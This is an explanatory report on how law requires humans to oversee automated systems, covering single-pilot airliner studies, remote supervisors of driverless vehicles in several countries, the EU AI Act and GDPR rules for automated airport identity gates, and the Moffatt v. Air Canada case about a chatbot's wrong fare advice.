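The two pilots on an airliner routinely check each other's actions and decisions. For example, a pilot may repeat an air traffic controller's heading correctly but enter a different one in the autopilot. The autopilot will fly the heading as entered, but a colleague who heard the instruction can spot the mistake. Sending instructions as text can also reduce misunderstandings.

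Software could perform some predictable checks of this kind. It is less useful when a decision depends on judgement, or when the instruments are wrong but raise no alarm, as can happen when someone transmits false GPS signals. The final report says the project found no technical or procedural solution that made up for the missing colleague. A lone pilot has to check their own work, and whatever caused a mistake may also stop them from noticing it.

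### The verdict, and the argument over it

Rutten and colleagues concluded in the final report that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not establish that one pilot is more dangerous than two, because the experiments were too small to measure a difference in accident risk and much of the comparison could not be made without details missing from the manufacturers. But EASA asks those who want to remove a pilot to show that it is safe, so the missing evidence counts against the proposal.

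Supporters of smaller crews argue that little happens during the cruise, that automation can handle most of it, and that airlines would save money and need fewer pilots during a shortage. Controlled rest strengthens their case because it already leaves one pilot alone at the controls. Pilots' representatives reply that a quiet flight can change suddenly. Tony Lucas, a Qantas captain and union president quoted by Forbes BiH, says, "When things go wrong, it happens fairly quickly." The proposed solo stretches are also about three times as long as a controlled rest, which leaves more time for something to go wrong.

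Supporters also cite earlier crew reductions. In the 1950s, an airliner could have a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, and technology has since replaced the last three. Those reductions still left two pilots to check each other, however, and removing one would take away that check as well as someone to share the work.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, objects that the real purpose of extended minimum-crew operations is to raise the limits on how long a crew may fly. The final report assumed that these limits would not change, and on that basis it did not expect economic benefits. Airlines would have to pay for new systems and training. The savings that supporters describe therefore seem to depend on changing the limits, which would require separate evidence about crew fatigue.

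Pilots want to protect their jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, so both have an interest in the outcome. After the study, a union statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* called pilots' concerns "substantiated, and now supported by science", while accepting that this was not a final verdict. The claim is fair for incapacitation and cross-checking, where nobody has shown an adequate replacement for the second pilot, but too strong for workload, which was modest for most of the pilots in the medical scenario.

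### What regulators have decided

The two-pilot rule remains in force, and according to its 2025 safety plan, EASA has redirected its rulemaking towards advanced cockpit technology for flights that still have two pilots. It will consider smaller crews only if the technology proves its benefit in normal two-pilot service. Such service could supply evidence that the simulator studies lacked, because an airline could record whether the other pilot or the detector first detects a pilot's drowsiness.

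In *Daily Memo*, the aerospace journalist Dubois called the outcome a "change of heart" at EASA, whereas the agency says it matched expectations. Developers are still working on the technology. In September 2026, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for AI in particular areas of aviation, as developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne.

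The same month, the US Federal Aviation Administration decided to stop issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two, and to rescind existing ones, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). Among Citations flown by a single pilot, these jets had about twice the accident rate of other models over 18 years. Because all the flights compared had one pilot, the figures do not measure what a second pilot adds. The agency also found incomplete training, improper checks and falsified records among those using the exemptions, any of which might have contributed to the higher rate.

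## What road law requires when no driver is on board

Aviation regulators have so far kept the second pilot, but some road legislators have allowed vehicles with no driver and must now decide who takes over the driver's legal duties. An ordinary driver notices trouble, has the controls to deal with it, holds a licence and can be prosecuted. Without a driver, legislators must settle separately what prompts a supervisor to intervene, what the supervisor must be able to do, who appoints them and who is held responsible for a failure.

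In the earlier example of a robotaxi blocked by a double-parked van, someone may have to authorise the car to cross the double yellow line.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow Level 4 vehicles in regular service. The Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, lets them operate within a defined area without a driver, and requires each vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", who must be a natural person. The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it.

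*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes what happens when a robotaxi cannot continue without breaking traffic law. The vehicle must put itself into a minimal risk condition, which in Germany means stopping in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. It then proposes manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must stay in, or return to, its minimal risk condition.

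The supervisor is therefore in the loop while the car is stuck, and otherwise works on request. Supervisors and passengers can deactivate the vehicle at any time, but it must be able to drive without continuous monitoring, report its own faults immediately, and stop safely if it loses its radio link. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste describe the supervisor as someone who monitors the vehicle from outside, which suggests more continuous work than the vehicle requirements imply.

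The qualifications are demanding. Under the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance that fills in the details of the Act, a technical supervisor needs:

- a degree or state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering
- training from the vehicle's manufacturer
- a driving licence for that class of vehicle
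- a record that shows they are reliable, which more than three penalty points would rule out.

The engineer may delegate work to helpers if the vehicle's keeper agrees. Helpers need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade, but no engineering qualification. The manufacturer must retrain them at least once a year and test them on simulated breakdowns. Anyone who approves manoeuvres must hold a driving licence. An operator could therefore have a former bus driver deal with the double-parked van, with an engineer as the appointed supervisor.

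An engineer's knowledge is probably more useful after a fault. Before ending a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate what caused it and whether it was necessary, and document the result. If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must take over and drive manually until the defect is fixed. If the stationary vehicle endangers traffic, it is removed first, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored data.

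These rules apply to regular service. For trials of autonomous vehicles, the ordinance instead requires an on-site technical supervisor who monitors the vehicle constantly and can override the system from there. German law thus treats constant monitoring as a safeguard for unproven vehicles, and no longer requires it once a vehicle has an operating permit.

### Who answers for a failure in Germany

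The keeper, normally the company that runs the vehicle, appoints the technical supervisor and must provide suitable rooms and computer systems. A qualified keeper may do the job personally. The keeper must also arrange a full inspection every 90 days and a check before each day's service. The daily check begins with a test drive and covers the brakes, steering, tyres and sensors. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, observed that a private person with a car for their own use could hardly meet the Act's demands on keepers.

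The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and a second authority, usually at state level, approves the operating area. To get approval for the area, the keeper must show that someone can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres at all times. The second authority must withdraw its approval if this is no longer guaranteed or if the keeper no longer has the required staff.

If the supervisor approves a manoeuvre and the car injures a cyclist, the cyclist can claim directly from the keeper's insurer without proving that anyone was at fault. The keeper is liable for harm arising from the vehicle's operation except in cases of force majeure, which do not normally include software failures. The limit on liability for personal injury is 10 million euros, double the usual amount.

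A technical supervisor is harder to hold liable than a driver. The law presumes that a driver who causes damage was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. A supervisor is liable under general tort law only for a culpable breach of duty, and fault is not presumed. This seems reasonable, since the supervisor sees the road through cameras and acts on a proposal from the car. The cyclist does not lose compensation as a result.

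Insurers may try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste report that such claims often fail because software faults are hard to prove and access to the data is limited. A new EU product liability directive explicitly treats software as a product and should make some faults easier to prove. Member states must adopt it into national law by 9 December 2026.

These rules have not yet been tested in regular service. On 27 April 2026, the Federal Motor Transport Authority told the research service that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. Trials are running in many German cities, but the digital industry association Bitkom complained in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the move from trials to regular operation had stalled. The studies and companies that the research service consulted mostly blamed the lack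 of internationally harmonised rules and technical standards, without which manufacturers cannot sell enough vehicles outside Germany to make them profitable. The supervisor's qualifications may add to the cost, but they do not appear to be the main obstacle.

### Japan's permit

Japan's amended Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services since April 2023. An operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police, and must submit a plan for the service. The commission consults the mayor of each municipality along the route. It considers whether the service would benefit local residents as well as whether it would be safe.

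The operator appoints a "specified automated operation supervisor", who may travel in the vehicle or work elsewhere. A remote supervisor must have equipment that shows and relays what is happening in and around the vehicle, must check that it is working, and must end the automated operation immediately if it fails. The law requires that the supervisor be able to see the vehicle when necessary, which is different from watching the road continuously.

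Japanese law is also more explicit than German law about what must happen at the scene of a crash. A remote supervisor must alert the emergency services and send someone to the vehicle to deal with the hazard. The operator therefore needs people close enough to reach the vehicle, as well as a remote supervisor. If the operator breaks the rules, the commission can suspend or cancel the permit.

### Britain's three roles

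Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's responsibilities between organisations, and gives some to an individual only when that person is in the vehicle and can take the controls.

An authorised self-driving entity is the company, often the manufacturer or software developer, that vouches for the driving system. It must make sure the vehicle drives safely and legally for as long as the authorisation lasts.

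A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it while it drives itself. This person is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives, for example if it runs a red light, but must take over when the system gives a proper warning. If they don't take over in time, they lose the immunity.

A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so it needs a licensed no-user-in-charge operator. The operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, which goes beyond answering requests. The Act leaves the licensing scheme to regulations and does not specify how many people the operator must employ or what they must be able to see.

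Under the British definition of self-driving, a vehicle travels autonomously only if no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. A robotaxi that depends on a safety driver cannot meet this definition, no matter how rarely that person touches the wheel.

When something goes wrong, the government can fine the authorised entity or the licensed operator, or order it to put things right. A company that hides safety information may be committing a crime. As in Germany, injured people claim from the vehicle's insurer; an earlier Act of 2018 provides for this. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then.

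### What a UN regulation can settle

Carmakers want common rules because a vehicle that meets the German requirements may still need changes for another market. UN vehicle regulations allow countries to recognise one another's approvals, and UN Regulation 157 already covers Level 3 systems. Mercedes-Benz obtained the first approval under that regulation.

The newer UN regulation on automated driving systems extends this approach to vehicles that need no driver. In 2025, a Future Transport News report on a tutorial by two University of Warwick researchers described the regulation as forthcoming, with technologically neutral clauses on remote operation that do not specify practices. Such clauses could cover both remote assistance and remote driving.

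Neutral wording makes agreement easier between countries with different systems, but it leaves national law to define much of the supervisor's job. According to the same report, there were no agreed global standards for training, licensing or assessing remote operators. A common vehicle approval would probably help German manufacturers export, but service operators would still have to check each country's rules on who may work in the control room.

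### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits in stages. A company first tests with a driver in the vehicle, then without one, and finally applies to deploy the vehicle for public use. A robotaxi company that charges passengers also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission. The company must be able to pay at least $5 million in damages.

The department's 2018 rules for driverless tests required a remote operator who held the right class of driving licence, monitored the vehicle and could talk to its passengers. The operator did not have to be able to drive the vehicle remotely. In April 2025, the department proposed a revision that distinguished remote drivers from remote assistants, roughly as SAE International does.

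A separate state law, Assembly Bill 1777, took effect in July 2026 and lets police officers issue a notice of non-compliance to the company when there is no driver to ticket. The company must also give emergency services a staffed telephone line and a voice link in the vehicle to a remote human operator, and must respond when they tell its vehicles to leave or avoid an area. Police officers and firefighters can therefore reach an overseer even when the software has not asked for help. When a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, this may be quicker than relying on the car to request help, as in Germany, or on a passenger to call.

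### What US federal law leaves open

Congress has passed no national safety law for automated vehicles, as Infobae's *Estados Unidos quiere regular los robotaxis* (2026) reported, citing The Verge. Cities cannot set vehicle manufacturing standards, but they have some authority over how their streets are used, so local approaches differ. San Diego's council wants local agencies to have direct control of automated vehicles in emergencies, while a proposal in Washington, DC would limit each operator to 200 vehicles and delay commercial service until 2028.

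The federal government regulates the vehicle itself. In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cleared Zoox to charge for rides in vehicles with no steering wheel, subject to state and local approval. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of them over two years, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). The agency had also proposed allowing robotaxis without brake pedals, and its administrator said it was still creating performance requirements for automated vehicles.

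There are even fewer rules for the remote staff who support the vehicles. In the letter that opened his inquiry into these staff, Senator Markey's office (2026) pointed out that no federal standard required remote assistants to be sober on duty or set a maximum delay for the pictures they receive. Markey compared them with aircraft dispatchers, who also work remotely but are regulated as a profession. Some of his claims about state law rest on a 2020 paper and may be out of date, but Congress has not filled the federal gap he described.

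Unlike in Germany, federal law would deal more with whether the robotaxi needs a steering wheel than with who may tell it to cross the line to pass the double-parked van.

### The Minneapolis proposal

Minnesota has no state rules for robotaxis. A bill would have let the state transport commissioner approve operators, but legislators ended their session without enacting any rules, according to Route Fifty's *Labor advocates try to put the brakes on unregulated, self-driving Waymo cars* (2026). Members of the Minneapolis City Council then wrote their own rules, under the name Workers Drive Minneapolis.

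The Minneapolis ordinance would have required each robotaxi to carry a human safety monitor with a driving licence and immediate access to "steering, braking, and acceleration", as FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles* reported. Companies would also have needed a city licence and had to pay the monitor at least the minimum wage. The rule would have taken effect in October 2027.

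The Minneapolis proposal would have required a monitor on board however well the vehicle performed, whereas the German and Californian systems require one only during testing. Not every company could have complied by hiring more people, because Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel and Tesla's Cybercab has neither a steering wheel nor pedals.

#### Safety and jobs

Supporters gave two reasons. The first, reported in FOX 9's *Waymo in Minneapolis*, was that a driverless vehicle has nobody available to step in during an emergency. Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* listed cases in other cities where Waymo's cars had blocked emergency responders, passed stopped school buses and driven through a police stop. A person at the wheel could have moved the car or braked for the bus, but only if they were paying attention.

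Opponents cited Waymo's crash record. In Mass Transit's *There’s one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors*, the president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety said a study had found that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". This is good evidence against banning driverless cars on the ground that people drive better. But because the study compared the cars with ordinary drivers, the council can't use it to judge whether a monitor would make them even safer.

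The second reason was employment, which seems to have mattered more to the sponsors, since they put it in the ordinance's name. Councillor Robin Wonsley, who co-wrote the ordinance, wanted to protect nearly 10,000 rideshare drivers in the city. One driver told reporters that he helped drunk passengers get home safely and helped older people with their groceries. His examples support requiring an attendant, who would not need to sit within reach of the brakes.

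CBS News' *Proposed Minneapolis ordinance would require drivers in autonomous vehicles* reports that Waymo called the proposal "a de facto ban on autonomous vehicles" and said none of the 15 cities where it operated had such a law. The company also said robotaxis would help disabled people and women with safety concerns, and named several organisations for blind people that supported its arrival.

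Wonsley replied that the ordinance was not a ban and would keep rideshare companies and robotaxi operators on a level playing field. She was right that it was not a legal ban, at least for cars with conventional controls. But Waymo's rides already tend to cost more than comparable Uber or Lyft rides in cities with no such rule, and a monitor in every car would add a wage on top of the cost of the automation. The company therefore described the likely commercial effect fairly. Whether a city should give up a cheaper or safer service to protect its drivers is a political question that crash figures cannot settle.

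#### What happened after the hearing

More than 20 people spoke at the first public hearing on 22 September 2026, and the council held another a week later. On 1 October, the council passed the ordinance by seven votes to six. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it the next day.

Frey called the measure a back-door ban, but he also said cities should have a role in regulating robotaxis. In his veto letter, quoted in FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026), he objected that the ordinance did not address emergency response, traffic enforcement, liability, insurance or privacy. This objection is stronger than the charge of a back-door ban, because the ordinance specified in some detail who had to be in the car but, on Frey's account, left open who would be responsible for a crash, which German and British law both settle.

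On 15 October the council got seven of the nine votes it needed to override the veto, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Wonsley said she would continue, and before the vote she had promised another resolution centred on drivers' jobs. Neighbouring St Paul chose to study the subject before deciding on rules. Waymo was still testing in Minneapolis with people behind the wheel and had not yet started carrying passengers.

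### The legal designs compared

The table treats the Minneapolis ordinance as the council passed it, although it never took effect.

| Law and status | What brings the supervisor in | What they must be able to do | Who appoints them | Who answers for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: in force, but no Level 4 operating permits by April 2026 | A request or fault report from the vehicle | Approve manoeuvres, deactivate the vehicle, investigate stops | The keeper | The keeper, regardless of fault; the supervisor if negligent |
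| Japan: in force since 2023 | A stop, a crash or failed monitoring equipment | See and hear the vehicle's situation, end the operation, send someone to the scene | The permit holder | The permit holder can lose its permit |
| Britain: Act passed in 2024, full effect planned for late 2027 | Any problem the operator should detect | Left to regulations | The licensed operator | The authorised entity for the driving system, the operator for oversight; the insurer compensates victims |
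| California: staged permits, with police notices since July 2026 | A request from the vehicle, or a call from emergency services | Talk to emergency services and respond to their instructions | The company with the permit | The company with the permit |
| UN regulation: described as forthcoming in 2025 | Not prescribed | Clauses on remote operation, without set practices | Left to national law | Left to national law |
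| US federal law: no national safety law for automated vehicles | Not prescribed | No standard for remote staff's sobriety or video delay | Left to companies and states | Mostly state law |
| Minneapolis: vetoed in October 2026 | Nothing; the monitor is always present | Reach the steering, brakes and accelerator immediately | The robotaxi company | Not settled, according to the mayor |

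## Rules for automated identity checks, refusals and advice to passengers

At a passport gate in a European airport, a passenger places a passport on a reader and looks into a camera. Software compares the camera image with the photograph stored in the passport's chip. If the two match, the gate opens. Otherwise it stays shut, and a light directs the passenger to a staffed desk.

Mistakes by an automated passport gate seldom injure anyone, but they can let in someone using a stolen passport or make a passport's rightful holder miss a flight. The oversight that EU law requires depends on who runs the gate, what else the software searches, and whether a person or the software decides to refuse a passenger.

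### What the provider builds and whom the deployer assigns

The EU's AI Act applies its main oversight duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Under the Act, the company that develops and sells an automated gate is the provider, and the border police or airline that uses it is the deployer.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

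- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware that they may rely too readily on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it in a safe state.

At the gate, overriding the output might mean admitting a passenger the software has rejected. Stopping the system means taking the lane out of service. The provider has to work out what a safe state is, because a gate that locks shut could trap people during a fire.

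The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out duties for the deployer. The main one, in Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

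Neither duty is much use without the other. An officer cannot judge a doubtful match if the screen shows only a red light, and a better screen will not help a contractor's employee who must telephone a manager before letting anyone through.

Article 14(3) requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could program the gate to send doubtful matches to an officer and tell the police to keep an officer within sight of the lanes. But the Act does not specify how many lanes one officer may supervise or how long the officer should have to check each face, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Two airports could therefore staff identical gates quite differently and both argue that they comply.

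The wording on automation bias is also weak. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of this bias, but nobody has to show that overseers resist it. A warning in the training manual might be enough, even if it did not change what officers did.

Training requirements now depend more on whether a system is high-risk. The Act used to require every provider and deployer to ensure that staff understood AI. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they must take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Article 26(2) of the Act requires more, but only for high-risk systems.

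### What the Act leaves to transport law

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to most robotaxis, mainline trains or airliners. A system can be high-risk either because its purpose appears in Annex III or because it is a product, or a safety component of one, regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. For products in Section B of Annex I, Article 2(2) applies only a few of the Act's provisions, not including these two articles.

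Section B includes motor vehicles, rail interoperability, civil aviation, aviation security and marine equipment, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025). The Omnibus added machinery to the section.

According to the recitals to the Omnibus, these sectors' own laws are expected to adopt, in due course, requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. These include Article 14 but not Article 26. A future EU rule could therefore require a train manufacturer to build a system that people can override, without requiring the railway to assign anyone competent to do so. The railway's duty would have to come from other law, just as the duty of robotaxi keepers to appoint a technical supervisor comes from German law.

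Annex III includes safety components used in managing road traffic, but this entry covers the road network, not the car. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not software that only analyses traffic flow. Even then, the traffic-light system is high-risk only if a member state has identified its operator, such as a road authority, as a critical entity under a separate directive.

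The draft also lists a real-time translation tool for conversations between control centres, drivers and passengers. That example may be dropped, because two months after the draft appeared, the Omnibus revised the definition of a safety component, and its recitals exclude functions used only for user assistance, service efficiency or convenience. A transport operator could still argue that a mistranslated emergency instruction endangers people.

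### When a face check counts as remote identification

Annex III classifies systems by purpose, so a passport gate can be high-risk even though civil aviation has its own laws. One entry covers remote biometric identification systems, which identify people by comparing their biometric data with a reference database, without their active involvement and typically at a distance.

The gate described above only confirms that the passenger is the person named in the passport, by comparing one face with one stored picture. The Act excludes this one-to-one verification from the entry, and the Commission's draft gives a border gate as an example. The justification is that verification probably has little effect on people's rights compared with a system that can identify large numbers of people without their taking part.

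A software change that passengers might not notice could bring the same gate under the entry. If the gate compared the traveller's face with a criminal database at the same time, it would count as remote biometric identification under the draft.

A system that searches a database is not always remote. Metro passengers who deliberately walk up to a sensor that reads their faces as tickets are actively involved. The draft takes the same view of registered visitors recognised by a "smart corridor" as they walk through without stopping. Surveillance cameras on the walls or ceiling of a metro station are different, because the people they identify do nothing to take part. A notice about the cameras would not be enough to make those people actively involved.

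The draft's treatment of watchlists is hard to follow. In one example, people entering a fenced-off part of a city square stand in a marked zone and face a scanner, which checks them against a list of terrorism suspects. The draft counts this as active involvement, so the system is not remote. A traveller at a border gate also stops and faces a camera, but the draft classifies that system as remote because it searches a criminal database. The difference may be that visitors to the square know about the watchlist, while the traveller knowingly takes part only in the passport check. If so, an airport might avoid the entry on remote systems just by adding a clear sign and marking a place to stand, which seems too easy.

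Having an officer oversee an automated gate does not change the gate's classification under the Act. The European Commission explains that human involvement cannot change the provider's intended purpose for a system, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A provider may claim an exemption for a system that performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not merely by adding a person.

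Border police must also consider Annex III's entries on border control. One covers AI that detects, recognises or identifies people, but excludes the verification of travel documents, such as checking that a passport's chip is genuine. It may also cover liveness checks, which test whether the face in front of the camera is real and not a photograph or mask. If the software also gives travellers risk scores that officers use to select people for further checks, it is high-risk under a separate entry.

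### Two people for one match

Article 14(5) also bars deployers from acting on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose ceiling cameras match a passenger with a list of people banned from the terminal, and other laws permit the search. Two checkers must confirm the match before a guard removes the passenger. They should probably confirm it before the guard approaches, since the rule covers any action based on the identification.

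As with the metro doors, the benefit of a second checker depends on how independent the two checkers' errors are. If each checker wrongly accepted 1 false match in 10, two fully independent checkers would let through 1 in 100. With the moderate dependence used in the door example, they would let through about 1 in 44. The word "separately" should prevent one checker from endorsing a colleague's answer, but both may still look at the same picture, so a blurred image could mislead them both.

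The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Border police therefore need a legal basis for using one checker, and a long queue does not provide one. The exception removes only the second verification, and the other duties in Articles 14 and 26 still apply.

This exception is easier to defend when the match is made at a staffed desk, where an officer can question the traveller and inspect the passport, than when it comes from a distant camera. A mistaken match at a border can still lead to detention or refusal of entry, so the law can waive the second opinion in some places where it may be needed most.

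The table applies the draft's approach to several versions of the airport system. It assumes that no exemption applies.

| What the system does | Remote biometric identification? | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply? | Are two checkers required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border gate compares the face with the passport chip | No | Not for this comparison alone; a liveness check may change that | No |
| Border gate also searches a criminal database | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the law considers it disproportionate |
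| Border gate also gives each traveller a risk score | Not for that reason | Yes | No |
| Airline gate looks for the face among passengers who registered for face boarding | No, because they take part | Probably not | No |
| Ceiling cameras search the terminal for people on a list | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the border or law-enforcement exception applies |

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, including biometrics and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being published.

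Some gates may avoid the duties for longer. The Act applies to a model put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Under the Omnibus's recitals, a model counts as on the market once its first unit goes on sale, so an airport company could install an identical unit in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, such as border police, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

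The Commission presented its draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting the draft, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The draft explains which systems are high-risk but contains little on how to oversee them. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on oversight duties, which might settle some of the staffing questions that Article 14(3) leaves open.

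### A refusal at the boarding gate

A passenger at a gate that the AI Act's high-risk rules do not cover still has rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies and which the AI Act leaves intact. Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

Suppose an airline's face-matching gate rejects a passenger with a valid ticket. If an agent at the next desk checks the passport and the passenger boards a minute later, the effect is probably too small for Article 22 to apply. If the passenger misses the flight, the effect is more serious because the airline has refused a service the passenger bought.

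The airline must then determine who made the decision. If the agent compares the passenger with the passport and is free to overrule the gate, the agent has made the decision. If the agent only repeats what the screen shows, the refusal may still be solely automated. European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

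The Court of Justice held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. A face-match result that gate agents almost always follow could count as an automated decision for the same reason.

Article 22 permits solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. If the airline relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the passenger obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

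A stricter condition applies to biometric data used to identify someone. A solely automated decision can be based on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards must be in place. Consent is valid only if the passenger has a genuine choice, so an airline that relies on consent needs to offer another way to board, which in practice probably means a staffed lane.

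Article 22 sets no specific deadline for human intervention. A review by email the following week might correct the airline's records, but the passenger would already have missed the flight. The right is useful only if an agent at the gate can examine the passport and let the passenger board before the doors close. Article 26(2) would require the agent to have much the same competence and authority if the gate were classed as high-risk.

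### When a chatbot gives the wrong advice

An airline chatbot that answers questions about fares would not normally be high-risk, so Articles 14 and 26 would not require anyone to oversee it. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, but telling users this does not make the chatbot's answers more accurate. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* says the requirement does not cover a tool that only helps a human representative who gives the final answer.

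Ordinary negligence law can fill part of this gap, as shown by *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two full-price tickets and was refused the discount.

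To succeed, Moffatt had to show that:

- the airline owed a duty of care
- its statement was untrue or misleading
- it made the statement negligently
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The link to the correct page did not help the airline's defence, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

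The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. (The fares and taxes it itemised actually give damages of C$670.88, so Moffatt seems to have lost C$20 to faulty addition.)

Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it used, and the decision does not mention any checks on the chatbot's answers. A member of staff acknowledged the "misleading words" and noted the problem for correction only in February 2023, after Moffatt had sent a screenshot. Someone could have found the contradiction earlier by comparing the chatbot's answers to routine questions with the airline's published policy.

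This was a small-claims decision under British Columbia law, and courts elsewhere need not follow it. The standard was reasonable care, and the decision did not hold that a person must approve every answer. An airline might meet the standard by testing the chatbot regularly and correcting it promptly.

Wrong automated advice can also lead to a refusal at the gate. Suppose a chatbot tells a passenger that an expired identity card is enough for a flight, and the boarding gate rejects the card. The passenger asks for a person, and an agent checks the card and correctly upholds the refusal. Human review at the gate cannot save the trip, because the chatbot had already given the wrong advice. On the Canadian tribunal's reasoning, the passenger could still claim for the wasted fare, and the airline would have to explain what care it had taken to make the chatbot's answers accurate.

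## How operators select, train and authorise overseers

The EU's AI Act leaves deployers of high-risk systems to work out what competence, training and authority each overseer needs. American companies with driverless vehicles have even more freedom, because no federal standard sets qualifications for their remote staff. In February and March 2026, seven of these companies described their rules in replies to an inquiry by Senator Markey. The letters are better evidence of the companies' rules than of how well staff follow them.

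### Who gets the job

| Company | Where remote staff work | Driving licence | Shift | Most they may do to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | US or Philippine | Typically nine hours | Suggest a path; one US team may also prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | US, held for at least three years | 7.5 hours of active work, plus an hour of breaks | Drive it at up to 10 mph |
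| Zoox | Several US centres | US | Not stated | Suggest a path |
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas) and Pittsburgh | US | 12 hours | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | US | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work, plus 80 minutes of breaks | Suggest or approve a driving choice |
| Motional | Las Vegas | US, with a few exceptions | Not stated | Suggest or approve a path, or direct it to stop |
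| Nuro | United States | US | Not stated | Give limited, structured input |

Motional makes exceptions to its licence requirement for a few people who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

All seven companies generally want remote staff who can drive, although six say their staff never drive remotely. McNamara wrote that Waymo's applicants need five years with a clean driving record and must pass tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. These tests suit the work because an agent may have to use a screen to judge a traffic light or a path round an obstacle.

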